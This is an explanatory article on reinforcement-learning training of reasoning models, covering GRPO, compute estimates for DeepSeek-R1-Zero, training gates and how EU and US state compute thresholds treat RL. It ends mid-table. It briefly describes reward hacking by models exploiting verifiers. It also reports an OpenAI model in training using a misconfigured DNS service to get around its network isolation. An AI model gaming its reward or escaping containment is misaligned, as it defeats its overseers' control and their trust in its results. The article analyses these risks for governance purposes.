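# Gating the reinforcement-learning stage in the training of reasoning models

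## How reasoning models are trained, and what a training gate is

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. Developers train one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training covers everything after that, and teaches the model to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Since late 2024, much of the progress of leading models has come from one part of post-training, large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reasoning RL is RL that rewards correct results at the end of a long chain of thought or a series of actions.

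A training gate is a condition that a developer has to meet before training may start, continue or grow. Governments and companies designed many of their rules on which models need scrutiny around one large pretraining run, and measured the computing it used. Reasoning RL comes after pretraining, and can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without changing that measurement.

### Pretraining

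During pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and code as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

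Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this stage as training a very large predictor, or "compressor". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what the model can do, according to the summary of his account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a different conclusion from the perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. The figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

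### One step of reasoning RL

Most leading developers say little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The paper covers two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition math problem whose answer the developer knows. The current model attempts the problem several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A verifier then scores each rollout. For math, the verifier can be a short program that looks for the final answer in a fixed place and compares it with the known one. For code, it compiles the model's program and runs it against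 test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the proper tags, but no part of the score depended on the quality of the reasoning.

The raw score doesn't go straight into the weights. GRPO first compares it with the scores of the other rollouts on the same prompt. If rollout *i* earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

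where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group.

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts and two reach the right answer. If we ignore the tags, each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

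The training program then changes the weights so that the tokens in the two correct rollouts become more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones less probable. The advantage determines how strongly each rollout affects the update. DeepSeek limits the update in two ways. The first is clipping, which means that once a rollout's probability has moved past a set ratio of its old value in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) omits this penalty, as several earlier large training efforts did.

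This arithmetic gives rare outcomes large advantages. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only about +0.38, and the single failure gets about −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Khatri and colleagues filter such prompts out. The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves some of the time, and it may stop learning from a problem that was useful early in a run.

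The verifier scores only the result, and the same advantage then applies to every token in the rollout. An answer that passes because of a lucky guess or a gap in the test cases is therefore reinforced as strongly as one reached by sound work. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. DeepSeek preferred simple rule-based verifiers for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned ones during large-scale training, though rule-based verifiers can also have gaps.

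A full run repeats the step thousands of times. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 from step 8,200 on. Large runs usually split the hardware. In the set-up Khatri and colleagues describe, one set of chips, the generators, only produces rollouts, while another, the trainers, updates the weights and sends them back to the generators.

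Mathematics problems are the simplest case. More generally, developers train models in environments, each of which combines a task with its tools and its verifier. A model learning to program might open files, run commands and read error messages over dozens of turns before the verifier checks whether the software works. The advantage formula is the same, but the rollout is now a series of actions on a computer.

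### The first results: o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known model of this kind. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 12 September 2024) reported scores on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average (the post's appendix gives 9.3% for single attempts), while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem. OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning.

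The jump from 12% to 74% may not be due to reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI's post doesn't name the model that o1 started from or say what else differed between o1 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a better test because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The reinforcement learning used only a fraction of the compute that pretraining did (3.75% by Khatri and colleagues' estimate, though other estimates are higher).

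R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek never told it to think for longer. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, both answer length and accuracy jumped. Changing one setting late in a run can therefore alter a model's capability abruptly.

R1-Zero's gains came on tasks where a verifier could check the answer. It did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. Its reasoning was also hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, using several other kinds of training.

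### Neighbouring methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older than reasoning RL and easy to confuse with it. In RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The update rule may be the same in both methods, but the RLHF reward estimates what people like, while the reasoning reward is based on checking whether the result is correct. Reasoning models generally go through both. In R1's second RL stage of 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. These preferences came from another DeepSeek model, not from people. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that this late introduction worked only because earlier stages had already made the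 model's reasoning solid.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model again learns to predict the next token, this time on a curated set of good answers, and its outputs are not scored. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand such examples before its first RL stage. After that stage, DeepSeek had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, added non-reasoning material, and fine-tuned on roughly 800,000 samples. Much of the data in that second round therefore came from a model already trained with RL.

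In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models this way. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, before either model went through its own reinforcement learning. A good score on a reasoning test is therefore poor evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Epoch AI also concedes that mixing these methods makes it unclear what counts as "reasoning training", which makes it harder to write a limit on it.

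Having a trained model think longer uses more computing on each question but doesn't change the weights, so it is not training. With o1, OpenAI raised the AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the consensus of 64 attempts, and to 93% by generating 1,000 attempts and ranking them with a learned scoring function. R1-Zero's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with a similar vote. A limit on training does not prevent these gains, so a test meant to inform such a limit has to specify how much thinking the model may do.

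### What a gate consists of

A gate has three parts: a quantity that triggers it, the evidence required, and the consequence if that evidence is missing. The trigger might be an amount of training compute, a score on a test of dangerous capability, or a point in the run. The evidence might be about the model (that it cannot do a certain thing, or does not try to) or about the safeguards around it. The consequence might be a full stop, a smaller run, or tighter containment while training continues.

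A training gate closely resembles an earlier idea, the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment, development, or both until it does. In its example, the capability is being able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily elicit that help. Without the delay, the commitment is only a statement of intent. A rule that only requires a developer to report a large training run also lacks a delay, since the run continues whatever the report contains.

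The most demanding form of evidence under discussion is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and that this documentation should ideally meet the standard of a safety case. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that several senior managers would review the document and that any one of them could veto the run. It is unclear which runs the requirement would cover, because "frontier" is not a numerical threshold.

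### Permission to train and permission to deploy

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. It defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to real tasks. A developer may need permission for one and not for the other. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability may not be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the company policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model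 over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching progress on safety.

Internal use falls between the two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Such a review can block deployment, but it does not by itself stop the laboratory from training the model further.

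A check at release is not enough, because a model can cause harm before the public uses it. A company's own staff use its models long before customers do, and may give them access to code and internal systems. The weights are also worth stealing, because anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards, even if the developer never meant to release it. Stricter controls on training are more expensive than a check at release, however. OpenAI's new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

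The remaining reason is specific to reinforcement learning. A model in pretraining only predicts existing text, whereas a model in an RL environment acts, and it may act on something outside the environment. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that was still in training used a misconfigured domain-name service to get around its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. A check before release would have come too late to prevent this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training its strongest models for 11 days.

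Designing a gate for reasoning RL requires answering several questions about the stage. How much compute does it use, and do existing legal thresholds count that compute? Does it create new capabilities, or draw out ones the model acquired in pretraining? How much can an outsider achieve by applying it cheaply to a model someone else has released? Can developers predict a run's training curve, and can they infer anything about dangerous capabilities from it? The answers affect which quantity the gate should limit and where to place the checkpoints, the saved states at which developers can evaluate a model. Finally, does a model's alignment change during reasoning training in ways that would justify stopping a run, and what evidence should be enough to let it continue?

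## How much compute the reinforcement-learning stage uses

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and by 2025 the largest training runs took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders usually have to estimate the compute of the RL stage by multiplying the compute per token by the number of tokens. DeepSeek has now published enough about R1-Zero to check such an estimate, and a widely used one is far too high.

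### Counting the operations

When a language model processes one token, each parameter (or weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. To train on a token of pretraining text, the training program runs it through the model, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. Pretraining therefore uses about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. RL uses about 8, because the model has to generate the token before training on it, which takes another 2.

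Some runs need further passes. With a drift penalty, the reference copy has to process every token too, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same values to compare RL with ordinary training: 2 for the rollout, and 2 for the optional reference pass. If a second model grades the answers, its own parameters count as well. Altogether,

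$$C \approx (2\,T_{\text{gen}} + 6\,T_{\text{train}} + 2\,T_{\text{ref}})\,N + 2\,T_{\text{grade}}\,N_{\text{grader}}$$

where each *T* is the number of tokens that go through that step, *N* is the number of active parameters in the model, and $N_{\text{grader}}$ is the number in the grader. A short program that compares two numbers adds almost nothing.

The compute estimate counts only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. This distinction matters for mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1-Zero, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token.

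The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that attention uses as much compute as the rest of the network at around 50,000 tokens of preceding text for Meta's Llama 3 70B, but at only about 5,000 for V3. The formula can therefore underestimate compute when chains of thought are long.

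Two runs with the same total compute can also divide it very differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits the compute of GRPO runs into generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 models, the best split varied with model size, the budget, the reward system and the test used to compare results. A larger model, for example, allows fewer rollouts or updates within the same budget. The paper therefore recommends reporting the split along with the total.

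### What the count leaves open

The formula has separate terms for generated tokens and trained tokens because developers throw some rollouts away. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, filter out prompts whose rollouts all scored the same, but only after generating those rollouts. If a developer trains on half of the tokens it generates, the compute per trained token rises from 8 FLOP per parameter to 10. If it trains on a tenth of them, the compute rises to 26. Someone who knows only the size of the final training set can't calculate this increase.

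Synthetic data raises a similar problem. When one model writes training data for another, whether the compute it uses counts toward the second model's total depends on the definition, and legal thresholds differ on this. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining budget of Microsoft's phi-4, which is an extreme case. In the same article, Epoch AI points out that standard counts also omit the compute used to train reward models and, in distillation, the teacher model.

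A model that learns to write software needs an environment in which to run its code, usually on ordinary processors whose work is not included in the model's FLOP count. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says it needs to run hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments at once, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Simple verifiers can also take time. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the rule-based checks did not need a model in the chips' memory, but they were slow enough that DeepSeek ran them alongside other work to hide the delay.

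RL can take up a large share of a developer's chip time but a much smaller share of its FLOP, which measure only the arithmetic the chips do. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and this usually leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. To estimate costs, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak capacity. For RL, its main text gives 5–20% and its appendix gives 1–10%.

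### The sum for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5,324,800 answers in total. Each token took about 10 FLOP per active parameter: 2 to generate it, 6 to train on it, and 2 to run DeepSeek's reference model. With 37 billion active parameters, that is $3.7 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. The rule-based verifiers add almost no compute.

The calculation still lacks the average length of an answer, which DeepSeek published only as a graph. The graph in the first version of the paper covers about 8,000 steps. Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens from it, with answers reaching around 8,000 tokens by the end. The average for the whole run is probably above 4,000, because answers grew even longer after DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length at step 8,200, but the limits set an upper bound on it.

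| Average answer length | Tokens generated | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | $2.1 \times 10^{10}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.24% |
| 8,000 tokens | $4.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.48% |
| Every answer at its limit | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.4% |

The last column compares these sums with the pretraining of V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (Epoch AI rounds this down to $3 \times 10^{24}$). Including attention would raise all three RL figures. It would roughly double the total in the last row, where the answers are longest, if attention's compute per token grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text.

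Epoch AI's early 2025 estimate was much larger, at $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 20% of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size, so Epoch AI used one from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each. This gives 65,536 answers per step, 128 times the actual number. The other inputs matter far less. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps instead of 10,400. It also used 8 FLOP per parameter, although it reached that number differently (4 for generation, because of V3's compute-heavy attention, and 4 for the backward pass). It named the batch size as the biggest source of uncertainty, but its example was an error of a factor of two.

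The chip time DeepSeek later disclosed confirms that Epoch AI's estimate was too high. The R1-Zero run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At the peak speeds Epoch AI uses for the H800, those chips could have done at most $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in that time with 16-bit numbers, or $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's estimate is higher than both.

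The estimate in dollars was much closer. Epoch AI put this stage at around $1 million, and DeepSeek's figure is $202,000, both at $2 per GPU-hour. The gap was smaller because two errors partly cancelled out. Epoch AI assumed far too many answers, but it also assumed that RL would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining did. If the average answer was between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long, V3's pretraining did 8 to 16 times as much counted arithmetic per GPU-hour as the RL did. This puts R1-Zero's use of its chips at about 2–4% of their 16-bit peak, which is within the range in Denain and Wu's appendix but below the one in their main text.

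V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU-hours, and R1-Zero's RL stage added 3.8% to that, close to the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues give. Including the other training that produced the finished R1 (41,000 GPU-hours) and the creation of its fine-tuning data (5,000) raises the share to 5.5%. DeepSeek reported these hours itself and left out its preparatory experiments with a smaller model. Still, the RL stage was about 4% of pretraining in GPU-hours and probably less than 1% in FLOP, so a rule that limits RL to some fraction of pretraining has to specify the unit.

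### The share since 2024

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. RL was only part of post-training, so it used less than about 1% as much compute as pretraining.

Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though it isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and a chart in its livestream about the model gives o3 ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI takes it to be RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on the AIME. A model with that little compute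 in total, pretraining included, would probably fail the exam.

Other developers used much less. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 GPU-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model. The conversion assumes the chips ran at 30% of their peak. If they ran at the rate R1-Zero implies, the figure is around a tenth of that or less. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates less than 0.01% of pretraining compute, based on 90 disclosed steps of 512 answers each and a guess of 10,000 tokens per answer. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, but that companies were working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the laboratories'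 RL spending as generally small next to pretraining.

A month later, xAI released Grok 4 and described its RL as running at the scale of pretraining. This is the company's own description, and it is less precise than a FLOP figure. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If xAI's description is accurate and the cost was split evenly, the RL stage cost about $250 million.

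Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because it had neither the time nor the data to do the same on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model. If so, OpenAI could multiply its RL compute for a year without a new large pretraining run.

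The clearest disclosure is Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), which announced a programming model built on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with RL scaled 20 times further. Post-training Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor gave no FLOP figure, and post-training can include more than RL. But if nearly all of it was RL, RL for Composer 1 used more than about 5% of the base model's pretraining compute, and the share passed 100% within a few months.

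Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, its May 2026 model, went to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from, the later training took almost six times as much compute. That later training included more than RL. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor followed its recipe for Composer 2, which begins with further pretraining on a large dataset of code.

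### Whether the growth had to slow

RL compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months once it makes up a large part of total training compute. If RL begins at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, RL would catch up in about ten months. Another year at that pace would multiply RL compute by a thousand, but the compute available for the whole run would grow only fourfold. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025 and expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow at about the same rate as training compute overall.

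Epoch AI's forecast of convergence by 2026 depended partly on a mistaken estimate of R1's RL compute. It assumed that the most compute-intensive RL runs were somewhere near R1's, which it put at about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The corrected estimate is 40 to 80 times lower. With the same growth rates and a frontier of $10^{26}$ FLOP in January 2025, convergence moves from about the end of 2025 to the late summer of 2026. But the original date could still be right if OpenAI used much more RL compute than DeepSeek, which it may have.

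If xAI's description of Grok 4 is accurate, a leading developer reached parity in July 2025, earlier than either date. Cursor's Composer 1.5 reached it in February 2026, but it is weaker evidence about leading laboratories. A company that starts from someone else's finished model doesn't have to spend compute on pretraining, so it has good reason to put nearly all of its own compute into later training. It can also keep increasing that compute quickly for longer, because it starts far below the largest runs. Cursor is now training a model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using ten times as much total compute.

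The best RL share for a developer that runs both stages is less clear. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed compute budget on RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With small budgets, more pretraining helped more than more RL, because RL did poorly when it started from a weak checkpoint. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Neither result is a good guide to the right share for a leading laboratory, because the first comes from a model more than a thousand times smaller than the active part of V3 and the second from a simplified mathematical model. They do give some reason to doubt that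 the share will keep rising indefinitely.

The supply of chips sets a firmer limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer can expand RL faster than its stock of chips grows only by taking chips from other work. Some developers can do that because final training runs use a small part of their research budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. But a tenfold increase in OpenAI's final runs would have taken nearly the whole budget, leaving almost nothing for the experiments those runs depend on. Suitable problems and environments also take time to build.

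The argument that growth in RL compute must slow is therefore sound for companies that already train at the largest scale, although xAI and Cursor have not given the absolute amounts that would show when growth slowed or how sharply. Capability growth need not slow as much as compute growth. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that RL has probably become considerably more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, so a run of the same size may now achieve more.

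## Whether legal compute thresholds cover reinforcement learning

A legal threshold based on training compute can miss reasoning RL in three ways. The definition of training compute may exclude RL. It may include RL, but the RL stage may use too little compute to push the total over the threshold. Or the law may require an assessment only before RL begins, when the model can't yet do what RL will teach it.

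The EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all count reinforcement learning compute toward their thresholds, though the EU does so only through non-binding guidelines. Under any of these laws, a developer can still make a model much better at reasoning with too little compute to change its legal status.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. This threshold had not changed as of early September 2026.

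Article 51 doesn't mention RL. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts compute used for methods that improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to updating its parameters, and RL compute does both. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

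Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. The Commission wrote this rule for synthetic data, but the same reasoning applies to rollouts that a developer generates and then filters out.

| Use of compute | Does it count toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the weights during RL | Yes |
| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Yes, if the synthetic-data rule applies |
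| Running a reward model to score rollouts | Probably, under the general rule |
| Training that reward model | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Generating non-public training data with another model | Yes |
| Running software environments on ordinary processors | Unclear |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

Providers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods, and RL can cause errors in both. The first estimates the compute of a dense language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. This formula suits pretraining, but in RL it leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts, including discarded ones.

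The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the average share of that peak they achieved. This can overestimate RL compute, because RL uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining. If DeepSeek had assumed 30% utilisation for R1-Zero's RL stage, its 101,000 GPU-hours would have come to about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is roughly 7 to 14 times the figure from counting tokens, if answers averaged 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Under the guidelines, providers should use the utilisation they achieved, so a provider with good records can avoid this mistake.

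The timing rules also cover later training. A provider should estimate the total compute it plans to use before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider still has to monitor its compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or is going to.

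The European Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model after pretraining starts as work on the same model, even after release. A company that adds a large RL run a year later therefore adds to the model's existing compute total. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, however, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

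Risk assessment has to continue throughout the life of any model already in the systemic-risk class, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A separate Code of Practice sets out more specific measures, including when to evaluate the model.

A provider might still try to leave the class through an early assessment, made before RL starts, when the model's benchmark scores are still low. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and support this with forecasts of benchmark scores. But the provider remains subject to the duties while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the provider has to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A large RL run that sharply raised the model's scores would very likely count as such a change.

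### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws set a threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 had used the same number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the order applied its reporting rules to models of that scale. According to Epoch AI, the order added up pretraining and post-training compute but left out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

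The order is no longer in force. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a more recent Trump administration order sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" but leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

California was the first of the three states to act. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer that first trains on a smaller scale and later adds RL must therefore count the compute from both stages.

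New York adopted the same definition by amending its RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version covered models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, along with any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cost test and the distillation rule, and took its new definition almost word for word from California. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), names reinforcement learning explicitly.

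Dropping the distillation rule matters because distillation can pass on reasoning ability that a larger model gained from RL. In an early example given by Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. New York now names the RL stage in its definition but no longer automatically covers a model that acquired RL-trained abilities through distillation.

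Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the act's definition also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of the three state definitions has a detailed list like the Commission's, so developers have less guidance on whether to count the compute used for a reward model or for data generated by another model.

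All three states require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. By then, the developer has normally finished RL. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. These assessments can therefore reflect RL, but they come too late to prevent harm during training. A developer that released a model before its RL stage would have to report again only for a "substantially modified" version. Large developers decide for themselves, in their published safety frameworks, which modifications are substantial enough.

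"Deploy" in these laws means making a model available to a third party, so it excludes a company's internal use. The states cover internal use separately, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. The state could therefore learn of a model after RL ends but before its release, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to start or continue a run.

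Illinois comes closest to a training gate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, starting in January 2027. But the statement is about the company. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists its contents as corporate identity, ownership, points of contact and fees. The duties concerning the model itself, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and annual independent audits, start in 2028.

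### A model that stays under the line

Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining and another $5 \times 10^{23}$ for reasoning RL. The total is $5.5 \times 10^{24}$, which is 55% of the EU threshold and 5.5% of the American one. Even with every operation counted correctly, the Act doesn't presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. Yet the RL stage may account for most of the model's gain in reasoning, as it did for R1-Zero with a much smaller share of compute.

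The next table keeps pretraining at $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and varies only the RL stage. The last row uses the split Cursor gave for Composer 2.5, with 85% of compute going to later training.

| RL compute (FLOP) | RL relative to pretraining | Total (FLOP) | Share of EU line | Share of US state line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{22}$ | 1% | $5.05 \times 10^{24}$ | 50.5% | 5.05% |
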